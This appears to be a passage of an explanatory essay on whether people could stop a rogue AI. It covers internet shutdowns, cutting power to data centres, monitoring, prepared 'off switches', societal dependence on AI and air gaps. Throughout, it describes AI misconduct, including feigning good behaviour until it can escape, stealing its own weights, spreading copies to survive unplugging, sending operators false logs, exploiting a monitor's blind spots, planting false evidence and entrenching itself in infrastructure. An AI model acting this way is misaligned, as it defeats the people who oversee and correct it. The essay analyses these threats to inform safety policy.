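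During Afghanistan's internet shutdown, CBS News (2025) reported that flights stopped because air traffic control systems went offline, and that people could not use banking services. AFP's *Error 404* (2025) describes chaos in hospitals and young people in Kabul holding out their phones on high ground. Some residents of Herat and Kandahar travelled to border towns to pick up a signal from Iran or Pakistan. In a worldwide shutdown, people could find a foreign signal only if a country had refused to take part, and an AI could use that country's network too.

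Iran has shown that a government can keep a shutdown going for months. In June 2025 it restricted access for nearly 12 days, according to the Internet Society's *Limited Internet in Iran*. It cut the country off in January 2026 during mass protests, and again on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked. That shutdown lasted 88 days, or 2,093 hours by NetBlocks' count. Ynet's *Iran gradually restores internet after record 88-day blackout* calls it the longest national shutdown on record, apart from North Korea, which has largely never connected to the internet.

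Cloudflare (2026) found that Iran's internet traffic fell to well under 1 percent of its earlier level, but most of the country's addresses stayed in the world's routing tables. Cloudflare infers that Iran filtered traffic instead of withdrawing its routes.

| Country | Dates | How complete | How long | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | June 2025 | near-total for about three days | nearly 12 days | Internet Society |
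| Afghanistan | September–October 2025 | under 1% of normal connectivity | 48 hours | United Nations, The National |
| Iran | January 2026 | near zero, with two brief returns | about 19 days | Cloudflare |
| Uganda | January 2026 | near zero | about 4 days, then partial access for 9 more | Cloudflare |
| Iran | February–May 2026 | well under 1% of earlier traffic | 88 days | Cloudflare |
| Republic of Congo | March 2026 | near zero | about 60 hours | Cloudflare |

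Filtering let Iran choose who stayed online. Ordinary people could still use a national network with local messaging and banking. Senior officials had special SIM cards that reached the global internet, and under pressure the government gave them to people in some other professions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026).

Some software evidently stayed connected as well. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that Bitcoin activity rose from roughly 20 percent of its usual level to more than 75 percent before the shutdown ended. This suggests that a 99 percent drop in a country's total traffic can hide large differences in how users are affected, though the data cannot show whether households could reliably reach their digital wallets.

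Exceptions to a shutdown would matter far more against an AI than they do when a government wants to stop protesters from organising, since most protesters don't have a special SIM card. Governments would want to keep their armies, hospitals and banks connected, and the AI would try to get in through each of those connections. In Iran, it could also have used the whole national network.

The small amount of traffic that gets through a shutdown could be enough for an AI to spread. During Uganda's shutdown, traffic at the country's exchange point fell from about 72 gigabits per second to 1. A one-terabyte AI model could cross a 1-gigabit-per-second link in about two and a quarter hours if no other traffic used it.

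### What a shutdown costs

Afshin Kolahi, a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, estimated that the 2026 shutdown caused direct losses of $30–40 million a day, or $70–80 million a day with indirect losses included (Arab Times, 2026). At the higher rate, 88 days would cost about $6–7 billion. Iran was also suffering from airstrikes, high inflation and a blockade of its ports, so it is hard to separate the shutdown's damage from theirs.

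Factnameh (2026), in *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, estimated similar direct losses. It took the digital economy to be 4 percent of Iran's output and multiplied that share by a daily output of about $1,016 million, which gives roughly $41 million a day. This assumes that a shutdown stops all digital business and harms nothing else, and neither assumption is quite true.

At the same 4 percent of output, a worldwide shutdown would cost about $13 billion a day, since the world produces around $115 trillion a year. The actual cost would almost certainly be far higher, because many rich countries depend more on digital business than Iran does, and Iranians could still use their domestic banking system and trade with countries that were online. That cost might still be worth paying to stop an AI that would otherwise kill everyone, but leaders would have to accept it while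 still unsure about the threat.

### Preparing to disconnect

Much of Vermeer's pessimism comes from his assumption that the United States would act alone and at short notice. He says that if governments had planned together beforehand, they could respond quickly at local, regional and national levels. He adds that engineers would have to restructure the internet considerably before anyone could disconnect its physical links quickly.

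A system for disconnecting the whole world would be dangerous in itself. Governments that already shut down the internet to win elections or suppress protests would want access to it, as would criminals and hostile states. A rogue AI that had prepared for a shutdown might trigger one before people were ready. National control would reduce these risks, but a worldwide shutdown would again depend on many governments acting at about the same time.

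Disconnecting one country would be easier than shutting down the internet worldwide, but the country would have to disconnect before a copy of the AI reached it. Vermeer thinks control of the American Tier 1 providers might be enough to isolate the United States. Iran has shown that a government can block nearly all of a country's foreign traffic for months while some domestic services continue. A traveller could still bring in a copy on a disk, though. Even if the country kept the AI out, the AI would have the rest of the world's computers and factories, and it would know which country had cut itself off.

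## Cutting power to the data centres

A worldwide internet shutdown would leave an AI running on every computer it had already reached. Cutting the electricity would stop those computers, and many people assume that someone could always do that. In September 2026 an interviewer asked Donald Trump whether AI might turn against humanity. People "always have something to stop them", he said. "We'll have a little gear. Boom." Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) took this as a hint at the emergency brakes that AI companies are building. The interview was with the British channel GB News, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart.

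### A few hundred large buildings

The case for pulling the plug depends on the size of AI data centres, not on a special device. Companies train their most capable AI systems on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity. Luma, an AI start-up, plans a site in Saudi Arabia that would use 2 gigawatts. Clark (2025) notes in *Import AI 436* that a large gas power station produces 1 to 2 gigawatts. A company can't hide a site that size from satellites or from its power supplier.

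In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI add that AI chips are easy to count and come from a concentrated supply chain. In a 2025 Epoch AI dataset of 500 AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power and China about 15 percent. These shares are rough because the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world total. If they are about right, the two governments could reach about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power without another government's cooperation.

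If an AI could run only in places like these, people might stop it by switching off a few hundred buildings. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a second MIRI paper (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), calls this "relatively technically straightforward" as long as the AI is still confined to data centres. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist in Canberra, thinks a kill switch is possible for a centralised system that depends entirely on its operator, according to TV3's *Mokslininkai įspėja*. He expects AI that has permission to control other software and machines to be much harder to stop.

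### Why the AI might already have left

In *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would know people could cut its power. It would therefore behave well until it had somewhere else to run, such as stolen computers or a data centre in a country that would protect it. By the time its operators noticed an escape attempt, it might already have left the data centre they were shutting down.

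They also doubt that companies would switch off an AI that was earning them money. When tests showed AI systems planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), companies decided that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was too artificial. Those explanations may have been correct, but a company that always finds such an explanation will keep its AI running until an escape succeeds.

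The reply is strongest when the AI is already very capable. A weaker system might try to escape too early and fail, which would warn people while they could still cut its power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did roughly this, and OpenAI contained them.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told CBS News that an AI could make 10,000 cooperating copies of itself, and that if people unplugged half, the other half would keep running and multiplying. Exame's *Por que não dá para simplesmente 'desligar a IA da tomada'* (2026) reports the interview. If the number of copies doubled every day, unplugging half of them would set the AI back by one day.

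### How much hardware a copy needs

Those copies would all need chips and electricity, which ought to make them easier to find. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that the places that could run a dangerous AI are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it.

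A one-terabyte model would fit in the memory of a single server with eight high-end AI chips. The server would use about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as eight American homes. The planned Saudi site could power 200,000 such servers, not counting cooling, so an AI that lost the whole site could keep running elsewhere on 1/200,000 of the site's electricity.

A server can also run many copies of a model at once, because they share the same stored weights. If each server ran 50, Coxon's 10,000 copies would need 200 servers and 2 megawatts:

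10,000 ÷ 50 × 10 kilowatts = 2,000 kilowatts

An AI could probably steal or rent that much in small amounts from many companies without any of them noticing a large bill. But nobody knows whether a superintelligence would fit into a terabyte. If it needed a hundred times as much memory, even one copy would occupy 100 servers, use a megawatt, and be much harder to hide.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models which fit on a single gaming graphics card matched the benchmark scores of the best models from about a year earlier. Benchmarks probably overstate how good small models are, since a developer can train a model to do well on them without making it equally good at everything else. Still, a home computer may soon be able to run a rough equivalent of a model that needs expensive servers today, and a capable AI might shrink itself faster than human engineers could.

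Cutting power to the largest sites would still stop anyone, including the AI, from training a more capable successor there. It would also leave the AI with fewer and slower copies, so people would have more time to look for them. That could be decisive against a system only somewhat better than human experts, but a superintelligence might need very little hardware to win.

### Who would cut the power

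Colgan and his co-authors concluded that if the United States decided tomorrow to stop a rogue AI by cutting off its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could legally do it quickly. They treat a power cut as the last of six steps, because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | developer or user of the AI | the AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
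| 2. Disconnect the AI and cancel its passwords | developer or cloud company | the AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | developer | copies are running on other people's machines |
| 4. Shut down the building | data centre operator | the operator refuses or nobody can reach it |
| 5. Order network companies to disconnect the building | network companies | they miss a connection, or the order has no clear legal basis |
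| 6. Cut off grid power | electricity company or government | backup power keeps the building running, or the AI is abroad |

An adversarial AI would try to make several steps fail together. Colgan and colleagues give the example of a medium-sized firm that adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and creates new accounts for itself. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. Even if the original developer knew, it could not switch the AI off, because it doesn't control the hardware.

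If the data centre's operator refused to act, officials would probably have to go to court. Cutting the grid connection would be a weak alternative, because large data centres have batteries and diesel generators, often with enough fuel for a day or more. In two recent incidents, on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. An AI that detected the switch to backup power would also be warned that it needed to move elsewhere. Some sites may not need the grid at all. A forum post, *there may be powerful ai safety levers in the energy sector*, notes that data centres can generate their own electricity and that energy production is less concentrated than chip production.

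Colgan and his co-authors think officials would most want a power cut in a middling case like the one above. In an emergency that threatened civilisation, people might ignore the legal obstacles. The police could surround a building and stop its fuel deliveries, or engineers could disconnect the generators. But an AI dangerous enough to justify this is more likely to have copies elsewhere.

A bill in the US Congress, the Kill Switch Act, would require AI companies to have a way of shutting down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security use it in some circumstances. The bill has not advanced in the House, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and the author of *Import AI*, told the BBC that society might want such a rule and that outsiders might need to check that the switches exist (reported in HuffPost Greece's *«Kill switch»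 για την ΑΙ*). The Brown University paper criticises current proposals for mostly settling who should decide to stop an AI and leaving open how to carry out the decision.

### Recognising an emergency in time

Cutting the power also depends on someone noticing that it is necessary. OpenAI says that an AI monitor now reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. The staff must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, which is encouraging, although the company already knew what to look for.

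Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks through its own monitor ten times each. Axios reports that the monitor caught eight of the attacks in all ten runs and missed half of the 40 in all ten. An AI that could work out which attacks the monitor always missed would have no reason to attempt the others.

RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, about a global cyberattack, shows what could happen after monitoring fails. Smith and colleagues ran the two-hour exercise four times, starting in spring 2025. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in total, and analysts filled the rest.

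At the start of the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories, for unknown reasons. The players have to advise the President at both points.

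The players needed to know who was attacking because the best responses were incompatible. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to mobilise forces to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government that wrongly blamed China could threaten the country whose help it most needed.

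The players thought some measures were worth taking whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could shut them down selectively. Many of the machines belonged to private companies, some of them abroad. In one run, they pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks needed to organise a shutdown.

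By the second half, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had spread so far. If its copies had doubled every day, there would have been 128 times as many after the week of investigation. The exercise also made the players' task easier by giving them the correct answer after a week. Real investigators might take longer, and an AI could plant evidence against China to delay them.

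RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments would struggle even to agree that an emergency had begun. The researchers found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs, and companies had no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. They recommend shared criteria, regular drills, mandatory reporting of incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* has since proposed three classes of severity, each with its own response, but companies and governments would still have to adopt them.

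### A shutdown prepared in advance

MIRI wants governments to build an "Off Switch" before they need it: the laws, institutions and technical systems to stop dangerous AI development and use anywhere in the world. Barnett and Scher suggest that the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of countries could control it, but don't choose between them. Its uses could range from shutting down one rogue system to halting all work on the most advanced AI for decades. They favour a long halt, but argue that people who disagree should still want the ability to impose one.

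Governments would need to know where the chips were and what the chips were doing, and be able to stop them. The second MIRI paper rates how ready the necessary technology is. "High" means that no technical obstacles remain, "medium" that a measure needs significant work, and "low" that nobody has a working prototype.

| Purpose | Measure | Technical readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Locate chips | track shipments from manufacturers | high |
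| Locate chips | inspect data centres regularly | high |
| Locate chips | move AI chips into a small number of registered data centres | medium |
| Locate chips | build chips that report their own location | low |
| Monitor or restrict use | install controls, including kill switches, at data centres | high |
| Monitor or restrict use | build controls into the chips | low |
| Monitor or restrict use | cover home computers | low |
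| Stop production | shut down chip factories in a way that other countries can check | high |

The measures that work on large data centres are mostly ready, unlike most of those that would catch an AI running on scattered machines. Barnett and colleagues concede that tracking down a rogue AI that had spread widely could be "effectively impossible". They suggest further research into options that include shutting down parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

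Controls inside the chips would help because they could make shutdown the default. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that need a valid licence to run. If the licences expired unless an authority renewed them, officials could stop a chip without knowing where it was. Engineers would have to protect the licensing system against a very capable attacker, and the system wouldn't cover chips that people already own.

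The authors want all this in place before a superintelligence exists because afterwards it might be too late. An AI that has never escaped is still in buildings people can find. Governments can also track a chip more easily when it leaves the factory than after several years of resale. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. One of their plans would therefore stop the production of advanced chips, which takes place in a few dozen factories. Governments could check these factories without finding out what every data centre was computing.

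This would prevent new computers from being built, rather than shut down a rogue AI already running on them. This version best withstands Yudkowsky and Soares's reply, since an AI can't escape to computers that don't exist. But it would still have the existing chips, and improved software could make those sufficient.

### Objections to a prepared halt

Satellite photographs can show a data centre but not what its chips are computing. Barnett and Scher accept that inspectors may struggle to tell dangerous work from ordinary work, and that some AI chips may be in secret military facilities. They offer the Biological Weapons Convention as a partial precedent, but it is a worrying one because the treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years. A hidden AI project would at least need a lot of electricity, unless better software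 reduced the amount.

A country might also refuse to join, or cheat because it expected others to cheat. Trump has rejected slowing AI down and said that whoever wins in AI wins, according to HuffPost Greece. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also at MIRI, propose an agreement led by the United States and China, with extensive verification because neither trusts the other. In China, a national standards committee issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). That suggests Chinese officials take such emergencies seriously, but the guide covers handling them at home and does not commit China to stop AI development.

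Anyone who controlled the Off Switch would have great power over everybody else. The measures MIRI lists include tracking where leading AI researchers go and monitoring their computers. MIRI acknowledges that someone could abuse the system for authoritarian ends, but thinks a treaty with the same rules for every country would make this less likely. It also considers such a treaty safer than letting one government win a race to superintelligence. An AI could also try to use the switch, for instance to turn off systems people were using to defend themselves. People would then need a way to turn those systems back on.

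A halt would delay any good that more advanced AI might do. MIRI's proposed treaty would let people keep using existing AI that is safe, which would make a planned halt much less disruptive than a sudden power cut. But it would not help patients whose diseases only a more capable system could cure, and there would be many of them if the halt lasted decades. Whether that is worth accepting depends on how likely one thinks the same system would be to kill everybody.

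## Living without AI after depending on it

MIRI's proposed halt would let people keep the AI they already use. A firm, town or country could go further and stop using AI altogether, and it would not need to find hidden chips to do so. The difficulty is dependence, meaning the harm that a person, firm or state would suffer from losing AI or the systems it runs. If that harm were great enough, people might be unable to stop using AI even if no AI had attacked them or tried to prevent them from stopping.

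### Machines nobody can afford to switch off

The best-known version of this argument is in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a Wired essay by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy quoted a passage that had troubled him in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

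Kaczynski thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, not because people meant to hand over power or machines seized it. Eventually, the decisions needed to run society would be too complex for any person to make well. People would be "so dependent on [the machines] that turning them off would amount to suicide".

People in rich countries already depend on electricity to roughly this degree. A year without it would kill many of them, but the grid doesn't control them, because people decide what to do with the power. The machines Kaczynski described would also make the decisions. He also considered a future in which a small elite kept control of the machines and no longer needed anyone else's work.

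Joy took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who said that the changes in Kurzweil's scenario, in which people merge with robots, would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis seems to have found this reassuring, but Kaczynski could have made the same prediction as a warning.

### How people could lose control gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a drift might happen. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because economies, states and cultures have never been able to run without people. They have therefore had to keep people reasonably well. If AI could do the work instead, that second reason would disappear, and votes and purchases would lose much of their influence too.

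About 60 percent of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of demand. Workers spend what they earn, and firms make what workers want to buy. Competition starts to change this once AI can do a job better or more cheaply, because a firm that keeps its human staff then loses business to one that doesn't. A firm whose managers check every decision also loses to one that lets AI decide. Employers and students then stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes human workers even less useful.

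As wages shrink, firms have less reason to make things for people. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but have little say in what the economy produces. In the harsher one, people struggle to afford food because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers and police. Even a dictator has to worry that his soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and can listen less to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would have even less reason to listen. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft new laws and interpret existing ones.

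Culture has depended on people too, because ideas could spread only from one person to another. Beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to die out with those communities. AI can already write songs and stories, recommend them and keep people company, and it may eventually make up much of the audience. As more people use AI to talk, learn and find entertainment, anyone who doesn't misses more of what friends and colleagues are doing. According to the paper, some parts of culture may become impossible to take part in without AI, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

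Fixing one of these systems can weaken another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, it would solve the problem of falling wages, but citizens who used to fund the state would now depend on it. Companies could also spend their AI profits on lobbying and advertising to protect their position. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping all this.

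Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, while real societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. He thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off major conflict before the technology arrives. There are small signs of resistance in the market. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 23 percent of the small businesses surveyed had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work.

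People can also make a government give up a technology that works. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 after decades of protest, but it had coal, gas, wind and imported electricity to use instead. Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that the drift would continue to its end without interruption. It is less useful for judging whether people would resist while enough of them could still do the work that AI had taken over.

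### Use and dependence

Estimates of how many firms use AI range from about a fifth to nearly nine-tenths. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of American firms used it in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the share was 32 percent, because large firms use AI more. TechInformed reported that the share of firms was just over 21 percent by the second quarter of 2026.

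Other surveys differ in whom they ask and what they ask. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports that 69 percent of firms used some kind of AI, based on a survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The highest figure, 86 percent, comes from a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through its own training programme, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Even the Census figures are hard to compare over time. In November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to AI use in any business function, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

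OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, but that figure doesn't measure how much they depend on it. A student who asks ChatGPT to improve an essay, for example, could still hand in the essay without it. Measuring dependence requires knowing what would stop if the AI became unavailable, and how long people could wait for it to come back.

By that test, most firms do not yet depend heavily on AI. Only 15 percent of the businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated it into their core operations. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that 6 percent of workers who used AI let it run tasks with minimal human involvement. In the four-country survey, more than 90 percent of firms said AI had not affected employment between 2023 and 2025, so most of the people who did the work before AI are presumably still there.

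The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that 78 percent of small businesses using AI said limiting their access would slow their growth, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). Slower growth would not necessarily force them to close.

Programmers may already depend on AI more than other workers do. MHL News reports that among small-business workers who used AI and did technical or coding work, 86 percent used AI for that work. A programmer who lost the tool could go back to writing code by hand, but repairing a large program that AI had written and no person had ever read would be much harder.

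Adoption surveys provide little information about the power, finance, health and defence sectors, where a failure could be most dangerous. AI is already used in all four. The table gives rough judgements, not measurements, of what would happen if that AI stopped working.

| Use of AI | If it stopped tomorrow | What would create dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting electricity demand | less accurate forecasts and higher costs | AI runs the grid and nobody can do it by hand |
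| Spotting bank fraud | more fraud, or more blocked payments | payments cannot go through without AI approval |
| Flagging urgent hospital scans | longer waits for some urgent patients | the hospital has too few radiologists to read the scans |
| Sorting surveillance images | slower analysis and missed targets | weapons rely on AI to respond in time |

Some patients might die in the third case, so even modest use of AI can matter greatly to the people it affects. But a country could survive all four losses in the middle column.

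Firms can move towards the right-hand column without dismissing anyone or deciding to depend on AI. In the PYMNTS survey, 26 percent of businesses had responded to AI by skipping a hire, ending a contract, cutting hours or laying someone off. For every business that laid someone off, roughly four had left a job unfilled. Suppose a hospital has 40 people who can do a job without AI. If a tenth of those remaining leave each year and the hospital trains no replacements, it will have about 14 after ten years and 5 after twenty.

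### What happens when software fails

Early on 19 July 2024 (UTC), the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Microsoft Windows. Its software runs deep inside Windows, so the fault crashed whole computers, many of which crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines.

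That small share included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks, broadcasters and emergency call centres. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Hospitals postponed operations, and many family doctors in England could not open patient records. Deleting one file fixed the problem, but technicians often had to do it at each machine in person, and many also needed a recovery key to unlock an encrypted disk. CrowdStrike said that 97 percent of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July.

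Delta Air Lines took longer than its rivals to recover. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the failure cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, about $5.4 billion.

The CrowdStrike outage is good evidence that losing a little software in critical places can do great damage, and that manual repairs take days even when everyone knows the fix. It is weaker evidence about losing AI for good. The technicians had working telephones and electricity, and once they restored the same computers, people went back to work as before. People who gave up AI permanently would have to reorganise the work itself. But they could choose the date and prepare for it, which nobody could do before the outage.

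Cloud services have similar weak points. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted apps, banks and government websites in several countries for about 15 hours. Two automated programs had interfered with each other and left an address record empty. The automation could not repair it, so engineers corrected it by hand.

An outage on 3 September 2026 came closer to a sudden loss of AI. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at about the same time. Gândul's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini și Grok au avut probleme* says people in more than 70 countries reported problems. Downdetector, a website that collects such complaints, received more than 340,000 about ChatGPT, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

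OpenAI blamed its outage on a routing error, while SpaceX blamed trouble at its computing centre in Memphis. The companies identified no common cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* says it is unclear whether the timing was a coincidence or the services shared a hidden weakness. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (Schoon, 2026) reported signs of recovery within an hour. All three services were fully back in under five hours.

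A firm that kept Claude as its backup for ChatGPT would have had neither that morning. The coding tool Cursor, which can use models from several companies, had problems because both Claude and Grok were down. But most people could put off their work until the afternoon, so the episode shows little about the effects of a month without AI. The number of complaints is a poor measure of harm, since someone who can't finish a birthday poem may complain as readily as someone who can't finish a legal filing.

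### Why it is hard to give up AI alone

A firm that could manage without AI might still keep it because its competitors do. The invented numbers below show how well two rival firms perform, with the firm's own result first and its rival's second.

| | Rival uses AI | Rival gives up AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses AI** | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **Firm gives up AI** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

The firm does better by using AI whatever its rival does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if the rival uses AI, and 4 instead of 3 if the rival gives it up. The same is true for the rival, so both use AI and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they could get by giving it up together.

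A government could change this by fining firms that use AI. A 3-point fine would leave a firm with 1 point instead of 4 if its rival abstained, and −1 instead of 2 if its rival used AI too, so giving up AI would be better in both cases. But no government can fine every other government, and Kulveit and colleagues expect military and economic competition to push states towards AI just as it pushes firms. A country that gave up AI would also have to worry about foreign armies that still used it.

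The table assumes that AI's benefits exceed its costs, which might not be true if AI often causes expensive accidents. Brian Jackson of RAND argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that a firm or country that adopts AI late but handles accidents better could overtake the leader. For example, if the leader gains 100 a year from AI and loses 95 to accidents, its net gain is 5 a year. A follower that starts ten years later with the same benefits and 5 percent lower accident costs has a net gain of 9.75 a year. It makes up the leader's head start of 50 about ten and a half years after it starts.

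This argument gives cautious governments a selfish reason to slow down, but it does not support giving up AI for good while others keep it. Jackson points out that if accidents spread from country to country, a country that got no benefit from AI would still suffer from other countries' accidents.

### Why the Amish can refuse

Some communities refuse technology that everyone around them uses. About 400,000 Amish people live in North America, and their numbers double roughly every 20 years. Their congregations decide which devices to accept, mainly by considering how each would affect family and community life. Many Amish people ride in cars but won't own one, and many share a telephone kept in a shed outside the house. Because they refuse only some technology, they can still use a hospital or hire a driver when they need to.

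The United States makes this much easier for the Amish. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Amish parents could take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Congress has exempted many Amish people from Social Security because they look after their own elderly. Outsiders build the roads, train the surgeons, defend the country and buy Amish furniture. They don't see the Amish as a military threat or as serious competitors.

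A community could refuse AI in the same way while people still ran courts and hospitals. If AI ran them, members might hire an outsider to deal with the AI, as they might now hire a driver. Competition for land would be harder to avoid. Rising land prices have already helped push many Amish families out of farming and into trades such as carpentry, and AI companies could bid much higher than neighbouring farmers.

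People who live without AI would at least keep skills that others had lost. If the AI failed, a farmer who ploughed with horses could carry on better than most, though he too buys medicine and steel from outside. But his way of life would not stop an AI from taking over the country around him, and he would then need the AI's permission to continue it.

### Keeping the old methods working

People can keep using AI and still avoid much of the dependence if they maintain another way of doing the work. Jackson recommends that a person who lets an AI manage her money keep some in an account the AI can't access, and that firms include AI failures in their emergency plans and limit how much an AI can do before someone checks it. Jackson also recommends that companies running power grids and other essential services be able to return to manual or older systems, even though these are less efficient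 and cost money to maintain.

Going back to manual control has worked in a real emergency. In December 2015, hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The companies sent workers to the substations to close the switches by hand, and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because their equipment still had manual switches and their staff knew how to use them.

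Workers forget skills they don't practise, so a firm would have to run without AI regularly, perhaps for a day each month. It would pay for that while its rivals did not, which is the same problem as in the payoff table. Jackson notes that firms may also hesitate to protect themselves if they expect trouble to reach them through less careful firms anyway. Governments could require manual backups, as many already require hospitals to have emergency generators.

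Resilience can also mean keeping the AI running. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient against rivals during the transition to very advanced AI. That may be sensible against a foreign attack, but an industry that can keep AI running through a war may also be harder to shut down when the AI itself is the danger.

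### What the AI needs from people

AI also depends on people, because it cannot yet mine copper, make chips or repair a power station by itself. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would therefore want to preserve people, who would be as important to it as oxygen-producing plants are to humans. It would need them until machines ran the whole economy, and people would have many chances to reconsider before then.

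In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) doubt that this would hold back a superintelligence. It might earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it or break into the systems it wanted. It could also embed itself so deeply in power grids, banks and communications that switching it off would harm everyone who relied on them.

Most of these methods would get people to work for the AI, though, so it would still need them. Workers could use this leverage only by refusing together, and many wouldn't know whom they were working for, because a job such as installing a cooling system would look ordinary and pay a normal wage.

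People can quickly lose the leverage they get from refusing to work, as British coal miners did. In early 1974 their industrial action forced the government to ration electricity and put much of industry on a three-day week, and the government fell soon afterwards. By the time they went on strike again in 1984, a new government had built up large stocks of coal and arranged to burn more oil. The miners stayed out for a year and lost. An AI that expected people to refuse could prepare similarly by storing spare chips and building robots that could make more.

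Workers at power stations and chip factories would lose leverage as robots improved. If hospitals and farms came to rely on AI in the same years, a strike by these workers would also hurt people more. A strike would therefore have its best chance of working early, but that is also when most people would see the least reason for one.

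## Isolating the AI instead of the people

Instead of people withdrawing from an AI, its developer could isolate it from everyone. The most familiar way to do this is an air gap, which means having no network connection to the outside. Armies and nuclear plants have relied on air gaps for decades, but they don't always work, because people carry things across them. Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site whose control systems were not on the internet. Somebody probably brought it in on a memory stick.

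### One building to guard

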